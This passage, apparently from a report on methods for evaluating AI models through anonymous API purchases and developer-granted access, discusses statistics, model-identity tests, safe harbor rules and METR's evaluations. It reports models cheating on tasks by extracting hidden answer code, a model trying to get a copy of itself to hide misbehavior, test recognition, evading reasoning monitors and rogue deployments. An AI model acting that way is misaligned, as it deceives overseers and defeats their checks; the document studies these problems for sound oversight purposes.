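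The evaluator then requests a *pinned version*, a dated model name that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model. A general name such as GPT-4o can move to a newer model at any time. Even with a pinned version, other parts of the service can change. One of OpenAI's older APIs returns each answer with a code that identifies the system's configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected these codes for two months by sending the same prompt from the same account. They received between 37 and 163 different codes for each of the four dated names they tried. A new code doesn't prove that the weights changed, because new software or hardware might also produce one. Still, the evaluator should record the date and time of every request along with the model's name.

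The record should also include settings such as the system prompt, reasoning level, tools and temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Epoch AI leaves the system prompt empty and uses each API's default temperature. In 16 runs on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, it measured a score of 55 percent for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic had reported 65 percent. Epoch attributes such gaps to different settings, but it often can't identify the cause because other testers don't publish their settings.

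Private questions reduce the risk that the model has seen the answers in training, but they stop being fully private at the first test, when the evaluator has to send them to somebody else's computers. If a model's weights are published, the evaluator can choose among several companies that run it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that the developer's own API often has weaker data security guarantees than those companies' APIs, so some evaluators avoid it for private questions even though it would be the natural reference.

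Finally, the evaluator runs the questions several times and decides how to handle failures. When Epoch compared companies that run the same open models, some returned errors or incomplete answers. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning setting that Epoch had sent through OpenRouter, so one model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Whether a failed request should count as a wrong answer depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator measuring what the model can do should retry the request, while one measuring how reliable the service is should include the failure in the results.

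Epoch also found that companies had more trouble serving a recently released model than serving older models. An evaluator who tests on launch day may therefore measure faults that disappear within a few weeks, much as reviewers of preproduction hardware do. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the faults were temporary.

### Which claims the results support

Public access is the best source of evidence about the service that customers buy. An evaluator can measure how many tasks the model completes, how often it makes things up, how often it refuses harmless requests, what it costs and how fast it is. These figures could be less accurate if the developer arranges the access, because the arranged service might be faster or have different filters.

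Speed varies with server load, so a single measurement is of little use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis repeats its speed tests every six hours, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, and sends several requests at once to imitate normal use. Costs also need measuring, because models use different numbers of tokens (words or parts of words) for the same task. A model that charges $10 per million tokens and uses 5,000 per task costs 5 cents per task, while one that charges $5 per million and uses 20,000 costs 10 cents. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore defines a cost per task, based on the tokens each model used.

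Success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure. If a model solves a new problem without help, it can solve problems of that kind. If it fails, the evaluator may have used the wrong harness or settings, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra illustrate. The format of the request can also matter. Epoch cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on a customer service benchmark through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

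Evaluators with ordinary API access can test safeguards as customers encounter them, by sending requests that the service should refuse. Even if the service refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate on such requests could still be 1 percent, because a service with that failure rate would refuse 300 in a row about 5 percent of the time. A failure rate on randomly chosen requests also doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed, because attackers keep rewording their requests until one works. Evaluators need the developer's help to learn how the model would behave without its filters.

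### How three testers work in 2026

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the number of questions and repeats for each test. The firm runs the 3,000 questions in one test once, and the 40 physics problems in another five times. It retries failed requests up to 30 times and doesn't publish results distorted by persistent failures.

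The firm's founders explained its finances in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Businesses subscribe to its reports, and AI companies pay it for private tests, but nobody can pay to appear on the public website. All its benchmarking cost only hundreds of dollars at first, but the cost has since risen enormously, partly because the tests have become more complex and partly because the firm repeats them. Its published cost of running the index covers only one run of each test, so it actually spends considerably more. The firm pays for some of its access and gets some through arrangements with developers, which may include private endpoints for models it is evaluating.

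Epoch AI funds its benchmarking mainly through philanthropic grants and donations. It publishes the full records of many runs, so outsiders can check how it scored each answer. When a model has no API, its staff sometimes test the model by hand in the ordinary web app, as they did with GPT-5 Pro on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Epoch AI also works with the companies it evaluates. Its *Our funding* page lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and several projects for OpenAI, which funded the FrontierMath benchmark. In *What is Epoch*, Epoch was still considering whether to test models before release and worried that non-disclosure agreements would keep it from sharing what it learned. It later accepted early access to GPT-5.4 and published the results in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

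Those results also allow a check on whether OpenAI's access to the benchmark raised its model's scores. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the three easier tiers, and Epoch had withheld the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The results give no good evidence that access raised the scores, but the easier tiers had only 53 withheld solutions, too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

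METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, relies more on cooperation. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it evaluates some models in partnership with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to test arrangements for outside evaluators. The September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was one of these joint evaluations.

The cost of a test depends mostly on how much text the model writes. At $12 per million tokens, 500 questions with answers of 10,000 tokens each cost $60. Asking 2,000 such questions four times costs $960. Long tasks with tools cost far more. ARC Prize's bills for testing GPT-6 Astra reached five figures. Even small sums add up if the evaluator tests continuously. DailyBench tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, and its creator gave up after 40 days because of the cost.

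### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of 500 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of all the questions the evaluator might have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 500, or about 2 percentage points. The true accuracy is then probably between 66 and 74 percent.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores contain sampling error. If both models score around 70 percent in independent tests of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 2.9 points. A gap of 5 points is then about 1.7 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 8 percent of the time. With 2,000 questions, the same gap would be about 3.5 standard errors, and equally good models would differ by that much less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

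The evaluator can compare two models more precisely with 500 questions by giving both models the same ones and comparing the answers question by question. Some questions are hard for every model, so an unlucky selection of hard questions lowers both scores. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap between the scores. The table shows an example.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
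|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 290 | 60 |
| Model A wrong | 35 | 115 |

Of 500 questions, model A answers 350 correctly (70 percent) and model B answers 325 (65 percent). The models disagree on 95 questions, 60 of them in A's favor. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of 95, divided by 500, or 1.9 points. The 5-point gap is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. If the models' successes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 220 questions, and pairing would not have reduced the standard error.

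Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones. Models often give different answers to the same question, and repeats average this out. In Epoch's two tests of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard problems, the model solved six each time, but only four were the same. But repeats can't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions, just as repeated tests of one graphics card don't show whether the card is typical. Suppose the model's chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. On a 500-question test, asking each question four times would reduce the standard error from 2 points to 1.7, while asking 2,000 different questions once would reduce it to 1.

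Small benchmarks are poor at telling good models apart. Epoch tried several prompts and temperatures with one model on GPQA Diamond and got average scores from 74 to 80 percent. It could not tell whether the settings affected the scores, because with 198 questions the standard error of a single run is about 3 points.

### Testing which model is answering

An evaluator who has paid for a particular model also wants proof that it produced the answers. Asking the model for its name is not enough, because it may correctly identify its family but not its exact size, and a seller can instruct it to give a false name.

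Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers statistically instead. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. A program then takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the API and mixed pairs, and combines the averages in a statistic called Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

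discrepancy = average match within the copy + average match within the API − 2 × average match in mixed pairs

If both sources run the same model in the same way, pairs with one answer from each source match about as often as pairs from a single source, and the discrepancy is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but mixed pairs match at only 9. The discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the sources differ.

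In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected an altered model 77.4 percent of the time. The alterations included rounding the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test detected slight rounding much less often.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon. Some of the 11 differed as much as an entirely different model would. Testing an endpoint cost at most 93 cents. The paper disclosed that Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

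A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse, nor is its provider necessarily dishonest. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than those from Meta's weights, possibly because of a different setting. Across endpoints, the discrepancy was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. Still, any large discrepancy gives an evaluator reason not to attribute the results to the original model.

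#### What the tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to defeat such checks. They trained programs to recognize models by their writing, but the programs scored about 50 percent, the same as guessing, at telling a model from a copy with rounded weights. Ordinary benchmarks did little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2 percent on a knowledge test and its rounded version 77.8 percent.

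Mixing two models also hid the substitution. When the seller answered 20 percent of requests with a rounded version of the model, Model Equality Testing flagged a substitution hardly more often than it would for an honest seller. A seller could also recognize well-known test questions, as phones did with benchmark apps, and send only those questions to the real model.

Newer methods are cheaper and catch smaller substitutions. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that when a seller swapped models for 10 percent of requests, its 200-request test detected the swap between 33 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the models and prompts. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use simple prompts, such as asking for a random number from a list. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and these frequencies work like a fingerprint. A check takes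 250 requests and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models whose costs they analyzed. But a changed system prompt can also trigger a positive result, so the test can't prove that the model is different.

All these tests need something to compare with. For Llama, the evaluator can run Meta's published weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for GPT or Claude, so the evaluator can only compare one purchase with another, for example from two accounts or on two dates. This can show whether a reseller's GPT behaves like OpenAI's, or whether a private endpoint behaves like the public one, but not that both are the model OpenAI described.

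Some processors could provide better proof because they have a sealed area that can certify which software and weights produced an answer. Cai and colleagues found that this protection reduced a busy server's output by less than 3 percent, so speed is not the main obstacle. The provider has to install the system and let customers check the certificates, and an outside evaluator can't force it to do either.

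### Watching for changes

Evaluators who want to know whether their results still apply can also check whether the model has changed since the test. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely alternatives along with the chosen token. To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these probabilities for the first token of the answer. They estimated the cost at 14 cents a year for one model, compared with $146 for hourly Model Equality Testing.

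The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

The study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of them was a dated version of GPT-4o for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different configuration codes. The more likely explanation for this difference is that most configuration changes barely affect the answers. If so, the codes are too sensitive to be a useful warning, and tests of the answers themselves are better. The two studies covered different periods, so OpenAI may instead have started to change its systems more often.

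Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that detects changes to a model from its text output alone. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often it gives each one. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as other text-only methods of similar accuracy.

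An evaluator could run one of these checks just before and just after the main test. If a check signaled a change, the evaluator would not know what had changed, but would have a reason to repeat some of the questions before publishing.

### Whether the purchase is anonymous

Anonymity is harder to keep with an API than in a shop. A washing machine maker doesn't know which machine an anonymous tester will buy, so to be sure the tester gets a better one, it has to improve every machine it ships. An AI provider that identifies an evaluator's account could send that account's requests to a better model than other customers get. The evaluator therefore has to stay anonymous throughout the test, not only when opening the account.

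Under what it calls a "mystery shopper policy", Artificial Analysis registers accounts that don't use its own web domain and runs its intelligence and speed tests through them. This lets it check whether a private endpoint matches the service that customers get. The firm tells developers about the policy but not which accounts it uses. Co-founder Micah Hill-Smith said no developer had objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results. Telling developers also deters cheating, because they know the firm may test them again from an account they can't identify.

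An account that isn't in the evaluator's name may still reveal who the evaluator is, because the developer sees the payment details and IP address. In 2025, OpenAI also began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a person's government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. An employee can provide the ID without mentioning the test, but a developer that looked up the name might well find the employer.

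The requests themselves can also reveal that a customer is testing the model. Few ordinary customers send 500 unrelated exam questions in an hour, and anyone can recognize questions from a public benchmark. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend that testers spread their requests over several accounts, addresses and places and make them resemble normal traffic. This takes time and makes the test harder to repeat exactly. A simpler check is to split a set of new, private questions at random, then ask half under the evaluator's own name and half through an anonymous account. A large gap in results would suggest that the developer treats the evaluator differently, but detecting a small gap would take thousands of questions.

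Buying through a reseller would hide the evaluator from the developer, but the evaluator would have to trust the reseller to supply the right model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the official terms of service also forbid customers from reselling or passing on their access keys.

### Terms of use and the safe-harbor proposal

Evaluators who ask a model ordinary questions and publish the score rarely have trouble with the developer. Testing safeguards is riskier because evaluators have to attempt what the terms of use forbid. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit customers from bypassing its protective measures. A developer's automatic systems may suspend an account that sends many dangerous requests, and they can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal.

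In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages useful research. They proposed that developers make a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the research, or at least to offer a fair and transparent appeal.

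The second promise requires someone to decide who counts as a researcher. If the developer decides, it can favor people who are unlikely to embarrass it, much as a manufacturer can choose who gets review units. The proposal suggests that developers let independent bodies such as universities approve researchers instead. Developers reasonably worry that a criminal could claim to be doing research. Outside approval would reduce this risk, and the promise would cover only people who followed the disclosure rules.

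OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the limits of this protection remained unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paid researchers to look for ways around their safeguards. These programs give participants permission to attack a model, but the developer chooses the participants and the subject. OpenAI's 2025 program on biological risks also required a non-disclosure agreement, so participants couldn't freely publish what they found.

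Registering as a researcher also means giving up anonymity. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both registration and anonymity by testing safeguards through a registered account and measuring capability, price and speed through an anonymous one.

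## What evaluators need from AI developers

An evaluator using an anonymous account can test only what the developer sells. Some of the most important safety questions concern models that aren't on sale, or parts of a model that customers never see. To answer them, an evaluator needs *developer-provided access*, which the developer grants to evaluators it chooses. This may include an early version of the model, reduced safeguards or internal information.

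### What public access can't show

The table lists the main gaps, the access that would fill each one and the claim that an evaluator could then support.

| Question | Access needed | Claim it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safe to release? | The near-final model, some weeks before release | How much risk the release would add |
| What could models inside the company do? | The best internal models, and details of how staff use and monitor them | Whether a model could cause serious harm before any customer gets it |
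| What can the model do without safeguards? | A version that doesn't refuse requests, with the filters off | How much someone who got around the safeguards could achieve |
| How did it reach its answer? | Its full written reasoning | Whether it solved the task or cheated |
| Does it have abilities it didn't show? | The weights, with permission to retrain them | Whether more training brings out hidden abilities |
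| Had it seen the test questions? | The training data | Whether a score reflects skill or memory |

Some risks don't depend on a model's release. Developers use their newest models as agents that write code on the company's own systems, often before customers can buy them. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise, published in October 2026, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A customer could not have done this, because OpenAI doesn't sell access to that system.

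If a public model refuses to help with a weapon, the evaluator learns that its safeguards worked, but not how much it could have helped without them. The model's underlying ability matters if someone later gets around the safeguards or steals the weights. Developers therefore test versions with less safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report published with the model, describes one such "helpful-only" variant. In a simulated covert influence campaign, the variant outperformed Claude Opus 5 but fell slightly short of Claude Mythos 5.1. Customers can't buy this variant, so outsiders could check the result only if Anthropic gave them access to it.

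### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the calculations inside the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

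The paper starts from the fact that nobody can try every possible request. An auditor with black-box access tries some and hopes the rest would give similar results. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, which finds failures much faster than guessing. They can also retrain the model briefly to see whether its safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Documents about the training show auditors where to look for failures. The paper concludes that auditors with more access can examine a model much more thoroughly, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditors had.

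Whether black-box access is enough depends on the claim being tested. When a model succeeds at a task through an API, that is good evidence that it can do the task. But safety decisions often rest on claims about what a model can't do, and failures are weaker evidence for those claims.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper also discusses when auditors need more. But it overstates the reliability of black-box audits when it claims their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

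Later evidence supports Casper and colleagues on internal information. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't establish a limit. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, partly based on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

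The case for access to the weights is less certain. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that white-box access has been the most useful for finding harmful behavior and deliberate underperformance in models with published weights, but that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to black-box use of an API and is always at the developer's discretion. In METR's recent evaluations, the most useful additions were the model's reasoning and the company's own records, which a developer can share without handing over the weights.

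### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before the model went on general sale. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding harness, and answers to a questionnaire. METR's summary doesn't give the length of access.

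METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. When METR counted the detected cheating as failure, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

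METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. Its answer to the main question therefore relied more on the developer's information than on its own measurement.

After July 9, a customer with similar tasks could have discovered much of the cheating, but no customer could have learned about the incidents inside OpenAI in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behavior, but said it might worry more about a later model with fewer incidents, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

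That is a reasonable concern, but it means that the number of incidents alone is weak evidence about safety. An evaluator also needs to know how many the monitoring misses. It can estimate this by planting misbehavior and measuring how much of it the monitoring catches, which requires access to the company's internal systems. METR wrote that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the matter.

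METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The same terms had applied to METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

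### METR's study of internal models at four companies

METR had more editorial freedom in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI.

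METR concluded that these models plausibly could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against security measures. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Customers could not have reached this conclusion from their own tests, because the answer depends on what each company allows its agents to do and how closely it watches them.

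The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. The companies could remove or anonymize their own non-public information, and each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved what METR could disclose. The report notes any redaction that METR considered important to its conclusions.

The option to leave silently is the weakest part of this arrangement. Readers can't know whether another company took part and then withdrew. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is. Even if nobody left, METR had to write its private reports knowing that a company could.

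### What the developer controls

The developer decides who gets access, which version they test, how long they have and what they may publish. METR had ten business days each with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to its evaluation summaries (METR 2026 for Mythos; METR 2026 for Opus). For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. In both cases, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

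An evaluator that depends on AI developers for access has some of the same reasons to be cautious as a reviewer who depends on manufacturers for early graphics cards. METR is unusually open about this. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, it acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free computing from them.

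METR also appears able to criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In October, Anthropic expanded METR's access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in the company's offices on its equipment. One case doesn't show that every developer would react this way, or that a less prominent evaluator could be as frank.

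*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any of METR's powers. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit, and a bank can't revoke its regulator's powers. The objection about powers is the strongest, because it would hold even if METR's staff were perfectly impartial.

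The terms of the October arrangement answer part of this criticism. Anthropic can't veto METR's published conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can redact the evidence behind them. In the first major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know that much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it means.

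### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons not to let every evaluator see everything, the first of which is security. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it indefinitely without safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. Criminals would also want a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Outside evaluators are another possible target for thieves, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached, but the result could have been worse if the stolen key had been for an unrestricted model.

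Publishing an evaluation can also help people misuse a model. A detailed account of how a tester got instructions for a weapon would be useful to anyone who wanted to do the same.

The third reason is trade secrets. Anthropic says that some information about its computing and training is commercially sensitive, and that its redactions in METR's October assessment were meant to remove details that could speed up other developers. The concern is greater when one evaluator works for several competitors. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a code name for it. METR also considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets before publication.

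These reasons mostly justify controlling how evaluators get access, not refusing it. An evaluator who works on the company's own equipment doesn't need a copy of the weights. A developer can also let a reviewer read a full report and judge whether the omissions from the public version matter, as Anthropic did when it gave METR an unredacted report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Protecting trade secrets can justify removing a training method from a public report, but not an embarrassing conclusion, and outside readers can't easily tell which of these a redaction has removed.

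### Rules on outside testing

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models agree to supplement their own tests with tests by qualified independent evaluators. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed them, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator in good time and couldn't find one.

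Signatories also agree that, after release, they will give some independent evaluators free access to the model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. This promise goes some way toward the legal safe harbor that researchers proposed in 2024. But the developer still selects the evaluators, though it must publish its criteria. *Expanding External Access* suggests three levels of access that signatories could offer, and says that experimental work with the weights would probably take more than 20 business days. That is at least twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

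The Paris Call of November 2026 commits developers to much less. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer could probably satisfy this by continuing what it already does. The text sets no minimum time or level of access and gives evaluators no right to publish. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make results easier to compare. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA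 complained that the declaration is too weak.

In the US, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

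### Models that recognize an evaluation

A model can detect that it is being tested whether evaluators buy access or are given special access. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. If the model then behaves differently, this becomes test recognition, as in Volkswagen's diesels. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize tests, but a language model can infer that it is being tested from the text it is given, even if its developer never intended it to.

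During a 2025 test of whether it would flatter a user's political views, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, "I think you're testing me", and asked for honesty, as Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports. The testers admitted that the scenario was somewhat clumsy. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about the model's behavior without many more experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

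Apollo's figures for how often OpenAI's models mention being tested fell at first. According to Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the drop isn't necessarily good news. The model may have recognized 16 percent of the tests and always mentioned it, or recognized 80 percent and mentioned it one time in five. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in the same model.

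Newer models make the question harder to answer. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Buying access anonymously hides the evaluator's identity from the developer, but it doesn't make an artificial task look real to the model. Developer-provided access lets the evaluator read the model's reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning mentions that the task might be a test. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't rule out that a model detected the test without mentioning it.

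A better check would compare tests with ordinary use, as researchers did when they drove the Volkswagens on public roads. Only an AI developer can see how all its customers use its model. OpenAI now automatically monitors for misbehavior in every task where Astra uses tools for a customer. With suitable protection for customers' privacy, an outside evaluator could compare the rate of misbehavior in those tasks with the rate in tests.

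The comparison would need a lot of data if misbehavior is rare. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 real tasks. Even if it behaved the same way in tests, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior in 1,000 tests. A clean result would then be no evidence that the model had recognized the tests.

### Testing before and after release

An evaluator could combine the two kinds of access. It would test an early version with the developer's help and publish the results as provisional, naming the exact version. After release, it would buy access through an anonymous account, repeat the tests with the same settings and publish any differences.

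Asking both versions the same questions makes fairly small differences detectable. Suppose the early version answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and the public version 330, a gap of 4 percentage points. The early version alone is right on 50 questions, and the public version alone is right on 30. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

The evaluator would still have to find the cause of the gap. The developer may have trained the model further, added a safety filter or reduced its computing budget. If the evaluator also had the final model without its filters, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it could test that version to see whether the filters explain the gap.

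The developer also sees the questions in the first round, so the evaluator should hold some back for the second. If the public version did much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, the old ones might have leaked into its training. With 250 questions of each kind and scores around 70 percent, the standard error of this difference would be about 4 percentage points, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

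The second round can't repeat everything, because public safeguards may block the dangerous tasks, customers may not get the model's full reasoning, and the findings about internal use have no public counterpart. But it would show whether the early results on ability still apply to the product on sale. The developer would also know in advance that an early version that made the product look better than it is would probably be discovered.

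No evaluator appears to do all of this routinely. ARC Prize came closest when it tested OpenAI's o3 before and after release, although the two versions ran with different computing budgets. Artificial Analysis uses mystery shopper accounts for a similar purpose.

METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR (2026)) gives its observations from September 23 on an early snapshot of the model, and refers readers to its October assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information. The October assessment added knowledge about Anthropic, whereas the combined design would add a test of the version that customers received. Developers wouldn't have to agree to this second round, since anyone can pay for access, but their contracts would have to let the evaluator publish the comparison.
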